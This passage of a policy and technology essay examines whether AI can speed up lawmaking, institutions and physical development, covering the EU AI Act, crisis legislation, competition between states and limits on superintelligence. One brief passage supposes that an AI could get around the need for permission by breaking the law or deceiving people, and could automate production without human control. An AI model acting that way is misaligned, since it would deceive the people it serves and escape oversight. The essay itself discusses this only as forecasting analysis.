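|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's proposal to Parliament's position | 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 26 months | Drafting, comparing amendments | Lobbying, amendments, votes |
| Bargaining between Parliament and governments | To 9 December 2023 | 6 months | Finding compromises | Either side can refuse |
| Legal checks, translation, final votes, publication | To 12 July 2024 | 7 months | Checks and translation | Either side can still vote no |
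| Notice before entry into force | To 1 August 2024 | 20 days | Nothing | Companies and citizens can read the law |
| Preparation for stand-alone high-risk systems | To 2 December 2027 | 40 months | Technical standards, companies' paperwork | Comments on draft standards |

If AI had made the third step instant, the act would have entered into force after about 32 months instead of 39. The first step took two thirds of the time and included most of the opportunities to object.

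The slow pace of the EU's AI Act had one clear benefit. The European Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the governments were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and they added such rules. If they had finished within 18 months, they would have passed the law before ChatGPT came out, without those rules.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes that included a delay, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* (2026) describes the publication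 on 24 July as last-minute. The changes took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed them and six days before the first deadline.

The EU has delayed AI Act deadlines to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, the latter more than seven years after the law was proposed. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that explain how companies can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). AI could draft such standards quickly, but the committee's members would still have to agree on them. Even after the deadlines pass, in practice each country can enforce the rules only once it has set up an authority to do so.

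National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a broad pause in regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the same amendments also banned more uses of AI. A ban can take effect sooner than a duty to manage risk, because a company can stop doing something without waiting for a standard on how to do it well.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

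The best-known name for the gap between technology and institutions is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He later wrote that to establish a lag, a researcher must show that two parts of a society once fitted together, use dates to show that one then changed earlier or more than the other, and show that the fit became worse as a result.

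Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Requiring injured workers to prove in court that their employer was at fault made some sense when people worked with simple tools. Factory machines made serious injuries common and fault hard to prove. Ogburn dated the problem in the United States from about 1870, but most states introduced automatic compensation only after 1910.

Germany introduced accident insurance in 1884. American workers waited a quarter of a century longer even though the two countries had similar machines, so technology alone can't explain the delay. Employers, courts and voters affected how long it lasted. The fourth condition also involves a value judgment, since an employer who never paid compensation might have thought the old rules fitted well.

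Legal scholars call the growing gap between new technologies and legal oversight the pacing problem, a term Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used in the title of a 2011 book. A law can become outdated because lawmakers assumed a technology would stay the same, and a slow legislature may then leave it in place for decades. In 1986, when storage was expensive, the US Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a search warrant. Lawmakers assumed people would download messages they wanted to keep. Once people began storing years of email online, the rule exposed much of their private correspondence, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution required a warrant.

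But many new technologies don't need new laws. In June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He applied an existing rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they file. Broad rules against fraud or negligence can cover a new technology as soon as it appears, though courts may need years of cases to establish exactly how they apply. The pacing problem is worse for rules that refer to a particular technology and for harms that no existing rule covers.

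### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a larger version of this problem, which they call asymmetric acceleration. Technology could speed up far more than people's capacity to decide what to do about it, and simple arithmetic shows how large the gap could be. Suppose technology advances $k$ times as fast as it does now, a procedure takes $T$ years, and AI makes a share $s$ of the procedure $m$ times faster. The amount of technical change that happens before the procedure ends, in years at today's pace, is

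$$kT\left[(1-s)+\frac{s}{m}\right]$$

The AI Act took about 3.3 years to enter into force. If technology moved ten times as fast, 33 years' worth of change would happen in that time. Even if AI reduced two thirds of the procedure to almost nothing, 11 years' worth would happen during the rest. Lawmakers would have to finish in four months to face no more change than they did with the AI Act.

AI already advances quickly compared with lawmaking. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone AI systems by 16 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the slower end of the estimate given earlier, it will grow 16-fold during that delay.

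Deciding faster might also mean deciding worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who helped his brother manage the Cuban Missile Crisis. He believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". In that case, extra time to think and negotiate may have helped more than better analysis in the first hour would have.

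Delay can also occur before any procedure begins, because nobody responsible knows there is a problem. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, was breached in June, but the breach was not discovered until August. Notice followed in September and a hearing in October. AI monitoring for unusual access might have found the breach within minutes, and it could have helped identify whose data was involved. A hearing is harder to speed up because its purpose is to make officials answer questions in front of other people, who need time to learn what happened before they can ask good questions.

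MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before it begins. Treaties can take years to negotiate and politicians' terms last for years, so better advice may arrive too late to affect who is in charge. They suggest agreeing now on a sign that the explosion has started, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. They also recommend training civil servants to use AI and changing the rules that keep the best models out of sensitive government work.

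Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, is more worried about acting too early. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can lock a society into arrangements designed for a problem it has misunderstood. ChatGPT's effect on the AI Act supports his view. He advises waiting until the technology's shape is clear, but the faster the technology changes, the less time this may leave to act before the consequences arrive. Ball does accept some early measures that would help in almost any future, including transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. A government could also settle in advance who may act in an emergency, for how long and under whose supervision, without guessing what the emergency will be.

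### More submissions and faster officials

AI can slow an institution down by giving it more to read. Suppose a court receives 95 filings a week and can handle 100. If AI makes it easier to sue and filings rise by 20%, the court receives 114 a week and falls behind by 14. After a year it has a backlog of 728 filings, more than seven weeks' work. If AI also raises the court's capacity by 20%, to 120 a week, no backlog forms. The result depends on how much AI increases filings compared with how much it increases the court's capacity.

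There is good evidence that AI-written submissions are burdening institutions. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. In October of that year the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere, because moderators could not keep up with the number of AI-written ones. By then the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases worldwide in which somebody had relied on AI-fabricated material. Each one takes up the time of a judge or opposing lawyer who searches for a case that doesn't exist.

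Mass submissions of public comments predate generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used software to invent names. AI now makes each comment different, so officials can't just group identical ones and set them aside.

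Officials have started to use AI as well. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult identified nearly the same themes as officials. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year. The tools would shorten the analysis after a consultation closes, but not the weeks people have to respond.

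The public doesn't always benefit when AI saves officials time. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same assistant and found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

In excerpts published by Wiblin, Ball gives several reasons why AI spreads slowly through the American government. Questions that an official asks a chatbot may count as public records. An agency that saves money by cutting staff may be unable to spend it on AI, because AI has to come out of the computing budget. Young staff members often avoid these problems by using personal accounts. Some use AI to draft laws, and Ball said it was good at standard clauses but made mistakes when asked for a whole statute. He was speaking in September 2025 and models now draft better, but the budget and records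 rules would be just as awkward even if models drafted perfectly.

### Laws passed in days

Institutions can move very quickly in a crisis.

| Decision | Time taken | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Congress introduced and passed it on 9 March, and Roosevelt signed it that evening | Banks began reopening four days later |
| US antiterrorism law (Patriot Act), 2001 | 45 days after the September 11 attacks | Congress made most of its temporary powers permanent in 2006 |
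| US bank rescue, 2008 | Two weeks from the Treasury's proposal to signature, with one defeat in the House | The main financial reform took until July 2010 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Six days | Most of its temporary powers expired within two years |
| Swiss rescue of Credit Suisse, 2023 | A few days, ending on a Sunday | A court ruled part of it unlawful in October 2025 |

Institutions can act quickly in a crisis. Opponents have much less reason to delay, because they can no longer expect a better deal by waiting if the banks may not open on Monday. People also become willing to act on incomplete information. In 1933, the US House of Representatives debated the Emergency Banking Act for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen a printed copy of the bill.

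Preparation helped too. Officials from the outgoing Hoover administration had already worked on ideas for the 1933 law. In April 2008, five months before the crisis peaked, US Treasury staff wrote a memo on how the government could rescue the banks if it had to. Some of the thinking was therefore done before the count of days began. AI could help a great deal with this kind of preparation by keeping detailed plans up to date for hundreds of possible emergencies.

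Most entries in the table are decisions to move money, grant powers or forbid something. These decisions change information and rules, so they can take effect almost as soon as they are announced. The Coronavirus Act let retired nurses return to work within days, but new nurses could not have been trained in that time. After 2008, financial reform also took much longer than the bailout. American regulators didn't finish the rule that restricts banks' speculative trading until December 2013, more than five years after the bailout.

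A fast decision can last for decades, even if lawmakers meant it to be temporary. The Patriot Act and the Coronavirus Act both had expiry dates. Congress kept most of the Patriot Act's powers, while Parliament let most of the Coronavirus Act's powers lapse. An expiry date gives opponents another chance to object after the panic is over, but they still have to win the vote.

Acting quickly often postpones objections. When the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, the financial regulator also cancelled about 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. The bondholders had no chance to argue beforehand, so they sued. Two and a half years later, a court found that the regulator had lacked a legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal. Hearing objections afterwards is tolerable when a court can compensate the people harmed, but it is much more dangerous for decisions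 nobody can reverse, such as starting a war or releasing the design of a weapon.

### Competition between states

Rivalry could have some of the same effects as a crisis. If two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles its output every year while the other spends two years debating whether to allow such growth, the first will be four times as large when the second begins. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry. The usual argument for this advantage is that an authoritarian government can clear land, direct investment and ignore local opposition.

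Historical evidence gives this argument limited support. According to Dizikes (2019), a 2019 study co-authored by Daron Acemoglu found that countries that became democracies had 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise. That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Knutsen writes in *Playing the long game* that there is no consensus, but that the best recent evidence also favours democracies on average.

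The average performance of a type of government may matter less in a race, because the fastest country gets ahead even if most countries with the same kind of government do badly. GSDRC's *Authoritarianism, democracy and development* finds that authoritarian regimes have produced astounding successes and failures, while democracies' results tend to be less extreme. China has had both, with the Great Leap Forward of 1958 causing a famine that killed tens of millions of people and later reforms bringing some of the fastest growth in history. Being able to act without permission lets a government build quickly, but it also makes terrible mistakes easier. None of this evidence comes from an economy run by AI and robots, where the ability to approve factories quickly might be worth far more than in the past.

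A country that moves slowly might also catch up by copying. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) tentatively concludes that the leader in AI probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson expects the technology to spread a lot by default. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, and the new robots would then be built in Germany. A country loses less by taking two more years to decide if the leader is easy to copy.

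The armed forces are a good test of whether competition overcomes slow procedure, since they exist to compete with other states. Ball said that during his time in government the problem was getting the military to use AI at all. Even if the effort to connect its equipment succeeds, he expects it to take 15 to 20 years, perhaps more, because different companies made the parts and many can't exchange data. Some American nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin says putting AI into physical systems "takes decades", a little stronger than Ball's own wording.

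War can greatly shorten the time a military takes to adopt new technology. By its government's count, Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about two million in 2024. It bought cheap new machines from hundreds of small firms and let soldiers report what worked, without waiting for old equipment to wear out or connecting everything to one system. Ball's estimate therefore seems reasonable for upgrading an existing military in peacetime, but too slow for a country that is fighting for survival and can use new kinds of equipment.

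In peacetime, appeals to international competition don't always persuade legislators. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that differing state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is also a slow process.

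Davidson sees two ways for democracies to keep up if events move ten times as fast. They could give more power to one leader, which he considers extremely dangerous, or they could use AI to speed up shared decisions. For instance, two governments negotiating an arms agreement could each explain their political and military limits to an AI system. The systems would search thousands of possible deals and propose one within a day. The leaders would then decide whether to accept it.

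Faster negotiation would save only part of the time a treaty takes. The United States and Russia agreed to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009 and signed it a year later. It entered into force ten months after that, in February 2011, once the US Senate and the Russian parliament had approved it. With instant negotiations, the process would have taken ten months instead of 22. To save more, the legislators would have to say in advance which terms they would accept. Davidson similarly recommends having an international agreement to pause AI development ready before a crisis makes it necessary.

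## Whether superintelligence could avoid the slow steps

The times in the preceding sections, from drug trials to treaties, come from work that people planned and carried out. Those who expect superintelligence to transform the physical world within a few years argue that it might not need nearly as long. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Many steps are slow because people know too little or organise the work badly, even though nothing in nature requires the wait.
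2. A far abler mind could simulate an experiment instead of running it, run steps in parallel, find a route that avoids a slow step, or persuade people to agree sooner.
3. The time a step takes today is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take a superintelligence.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, claims that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting work (quoted in Denain and Ho, 2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts much slower progress, with a century's worth in a decade.

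*The future will be weirder than that* reaches a similar conclusion by division. If people could develop molecular nanotechnology with another 500 years of progress, AI that works 100 times as fast would need about five. But this assumes that every step speeds up equally. If 5% of the 500 years were spent on physical steps that AI couldn't shorten, those steps would still take 25 years and the total would be almost 30.

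Amodei takes a middle position. He expects the limits described earlier to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will get around most of them over time. He also expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the smarter AI would still have to wait for experiments and permission. Some of his readers object that AI could build better robots or nanotechnology, which would speed up the experiments. Amodei and Cotra could agree that AI will get around most limits and still disagree about whether it will take one year or twenty.

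### How many slow steps AI would have to avoid

Some delays come from ignorance or poor organisation, such as the years before anyone thought of using CRISPR to edit genes. But a project finishes only when every necessary step is complete. Suppose a technology depends on ten slow steps and a superintelligence has a 90% chance of finding a way around each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it avoids all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

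There may also be several ways to reach the same goal. If five independent routes each have a 35% chance of being fast, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. This is a good reason not to rule out Cotra's prediction, because a critic who is confident that she is wrong has to show that every route is slow, including routes nobody has thought of. The argument is weaker when the routes share an obstacle. For example, five reactor designs might all need approval from the same regulator or steel from the same foundry.

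An AI could also avoid waiting for permission by breaking the law or deceiving people, though Amodei assumes it would not. Cotra expects AI systems to automate physical production whether or not people still control them, so in some of the futures she considers, change is fast partly because nobody else has to agree to it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggests why the two sides rarely persuade each other. People who expect slow change have seen many predictions of a technological revolution fail, so they assume that any new one leaves out some obstacles. People who expect fast change often find that a particular bottleneck might keep growth below 1,000% a year but is no reason to expect a ceiling of 2% or even 10%. Both habits let people dismiss an argument without finding a mistake in it. If the time these steps take today is a poor guide, skeptics can't use it to refute a forecast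 of two years, but anyone who makes that forecast still needs a separate reason to believe it.

### Learning a lot from very little data

AI might need fewer experiments than people do, since people may learn far less from each experiment than they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, illustrates this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit of information a second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists use the time between them to work out the laws of the universe they come from.

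The aliens who send the grids think much more slowly than people. Humanity eventually gets access to the aliens' internet, reads their physics papers, and tricks one of them into making the first of a series of tiny machines. About three days pass for the aliens, and half a billion years for people, between the aliens' first attempt to talk and the point where humanity can act freely in their world.

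Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. One bit of data can at best rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million.

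But the story also acknowledges that even a superintelligence can't learn about a quantity from data that has no connection with it. For a falling apple, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory of gravity differ by only about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of general relativity, but it couldn't use the webcam to test it.

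The history of general relativity supports both sides. By 1859 astronomers had noticed that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein's theory explained the difference in 1915, and a better physicist might have used the same observations to reach it decades earlier. But astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 to test another of its predictions, that the sun bends starlight.

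The people in the story also have an enormous speed advantage. They get half a billion years of thought in three of the aliens' days, so they think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. The AI in Amodei's essay thinks at most a hundred times as fast as a person, which would give it less than a year of thought in three days. Even with their advantage, the people in the story learn a lot from the results of the aliens' own experiments.

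### Chaos, missing facts and steering

Thinking harder or measuring more precisely helps much less in the chaotic systems described earlier. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate add only about 20 days to a forecast.

Weather behaves somewhat like this. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend day-to-day forecasts by up to five days. Thunderstorm forecasts would improve much less, because errors at small scales grow faster.

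Problems resemble Yudkowsky's story when people already have the data they need but haven't found the pattern in it. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years. It then predicted many others within minutes. Mathematics and much of programming need even less data from the outside world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra computing power helps greatly with such well-structured problems but brings diminishing returns in open-ended, realistic ones.

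Existing data can't answer many practical questions, even ones that aren't chaotic, such as whether a new kind of drug prevents dementia after five years. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list limits on any superintelligence, including having to wait for experiments that it can't simulate precisely enough, such as those on living organisms or whole economies. They add that it's hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a specific goal, such as curing ageing.

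A superintelligence might also control a system that it can't predict. A farmer who can't forecast frost a month ahead can grow tomatoes in a greenhouse, and an AI that couldn't predict where an epidemic would spread could watch for early cases and respond to each one. Control is often the best way to deal with chaos, but somebody has to build the greenhouse or set up the monitoring first.

### Faulty parts and unwritten knowledge

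George Hotz, who runs a company that makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, thinks writers on superintelligence underestimate the difficulty of physical work. In his examples, suppliers send parts that are wrong or don't meet the specification, a device fails at random after 20 minutes, and a chip warps in the oven that solders it to a circuit board. Responding to a picture of a data centre in the ocean, he asks whether its designers have considered barnacles. He accepts that people can manage such problems, but says the speed of human thought generally isn't what limits progress.

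Better planning can prevent some of these delays. Suppose a machine needs 50 parts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and a replacement takes three weeks to arrive by sea. The chance of at least one wrong part is 92%. If the builder orders every part from two independent suppliers, the chance that both versions of at least one part are wrong is 12%. The builder could also pay for air freight to shorten the wait. None of this requires superintelligence, but an AI could do it for every part of every project.

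Spare parts don't help if a machine overheats after 20 minutes because of a design mistake, since the spares will overheat too. An AI with a good simulation could catch that mistake before anyone built the machine. Hotz's objection is therefore strongest for problems missing from the simulation. An AI that had read everything written about marine engineering would probably think of barnacles, but it might not anticipate how a new coating behaves after two years in the sea.

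In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Workers know which settings prevent which faults on a particular machine, and much of that knowledge isn't in the textbooks.

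Cotra replies that companies would have a strong reason to train AI on what these workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies are plausible, but the training needs the workers' cooperation, and trial and error in a chip factory is slow because each chip takes three months to make.

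Cotra and Lee disagree most clearly about when AI could maintain and expand its own chip factories, power stations and mines without any people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20. Cotra also thinks AI might do this without ordinary robots, by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades to develop such a different technology.

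### Whether AI becomes a superintelligence everywhere

Robin Hanson doubts that an intelligence explosion that made AI brilliant at mathematics and coding would also make it good at most other jobs. He imagines a country that trains its students only in mathematics and then gives the best ones its most important jobs. He thinks this might work fairly well, because people who learn mathematics easily can usually learn other difficult things too. But the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, since the world doesn't need much of it. He thinks AI could be in the same position if its skills don't carry over to other work.

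This is an objection to the claim that superintelligence will arrive soon after AI automates its own research. It doesn't affect what a superintelligence could do, because an AI that was brilliant only at mathematics and coding wouldn't be superintelligent. The best reply to Hanson is that AI may not need to be good at everything before it changes the physical world. If it mastered chip design, robot control and chemistry, it could create the tools to collect data on other tasks. AI companies could train it directly in those fields instead of relying on skill in mathematics to carry over.

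The philosopher Toby Ord gives some support to Hanson's view. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that even unlimited computing might not make today's kind of AI good at work where no program can score the results. Companies have relied heavily on automatic scoring in training, and progress may stall without it. Ord also distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a particular method or set of training data. An intelligence explosion could stop at the limits of its method or data, well short of the almost perfect reasoner that some scenarios assume.

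Ord also considers an AI that takes 12 months to build its first successor, with the next taking six months, the one after that three, and so on. Infinitely many rounds of improvement would then fit into two years. If no round can take less than one month, only five fit into those two years, and later rounds continue at one a month. Ord thinks a minimum like this is very likely. He estimates that rounds range from seconds, for improving the instructions and tools around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

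Twelve rounds a year could still produce enormous progress if each made AI much more capable. But Cotra's timetable depends on which improvements AI needs. Better software might come quickly, while an AI that needed a new generation of chipmaking machines would have to wait for the slow physical steps it was supposed to help avoid.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Denain and Ho think people have argued too much about how capable AI will become and too little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. Writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, they propose a way to estimate this:

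1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. One of their examples is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards.
2. State what AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they work and what laboratories or robots they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

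Repeating the estimate with different assumptions shows which ones matter most. The estimate can also assume AI systems that are only as good as top human experts. If a billion of them could develop something within three years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people who expect superintelligence to succeed would have to explain which extra ability makes the difference. The only public example Denain and Ho know of is Binder's fast-doubling solar design, described earlier.

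Engineers have sometimes shown that a technology was possible long before anyone could build it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He used an equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed, $\Delta v$, to the speed of its exhaust, $v_e$, and to its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\left(\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

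Escaping the earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 km a second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km a second, so the rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much at launch as it does once the fuel is burned. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 km a second, that ratio would have to be more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything.

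Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. The first satellite to stay above one point on the equator was launched 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbits but expected the satellites to be large stations with crews.

Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples because they support their case, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. For example, in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release controlled fusion energy within two decades. The physics allowed it, but more than 70 years later no fusion power station supplies the grid.

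A more serious problem is that the successes don't test the hardest part of Denain and Ho's proposal, which is estimating how long a technology would take. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed only that something was possible. The method is still better than applying one speed-up to all technology, because critics can check each assumption separately. But its dates deserve much less confidence than its conclusions about what is possible.

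### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing means building objects by guiding individual molecules into exact positions, where they bond. Many forecasts of very fast change include it because the machines might be able to copy themselves. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI and extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of artificial versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins.

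The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a machine of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second. One such machine would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of carbon material. But it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and if every copy did the same, the machines would together weigh a gram after about 13 hours. Raw materials, energy and waste heat would limit growth long before the number of machines became implausibly large. Even so, making more machines might be quick compared with developing the first one that worked.

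Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that general-purpose machines of this kind were impossible. To control a reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and there would be no room for so many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of going where the machine tried to put them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes already assemble proteins without them. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would work without water and hold molecules in place mechanically.

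Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow instructions, so Smalley's argument was too broad if he meant to rule out all such machines. But they aren't evidence that a machine could build almost anything, as Drexler hoped. In 2006, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency such systems would eventually achieve. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler since.

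If a machine makes one mistake in every 10,000 assembly steps, roughly as ribosomes do, about 97% of the 300-part chains it builds will be perfect. At the same error rate, a product with a billion parts would contain about 100,000 mistakes. It would need a way to correct them or a design that worked despite them.

Denain and Ho's method can at least show what a fast timetable would require. In an example with invented numbers, the goal is a machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals, and AI thinks 100 times as fast as the best chemists. Reaching the goal takes 200 rounds of design and testing, each building on the last, and people would need three months to design each round and one month to test it.

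| Who does the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People, as now | 67 years |
| AI, with today's laboratories | 17 years |
| AI, with laboratories four times as fast | 4.7 years |
| AI, with simulation replacing nine in ten tests | 2.2 years |
| AI, with both improvements | 11 months |

With faster thinking alone, the project would still take far longer than Cotra's year or two, because testing takes almost 17 years. Reliable simulation would bring the total close to her figure. Researchers can already simulate how a few dozen atoms react, though often only approximately. The whole machine would be far larger, and errors in the approximations could add up. AI could also reduce the number of rounds by testing thousands of designs at once, as long as it didn't need the results of one test to choose the next.

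The number of rounds is the most uncertain figure in the calculation. With 2,000 rounds instead of 200, even the fastest case in the table would take about nine years. If Smalley was right about general-purpose machines, no number of rounds would be enough. One way to narrow the range would be to measure how often a simple machine fails when it repeats the same bonding step a million times.
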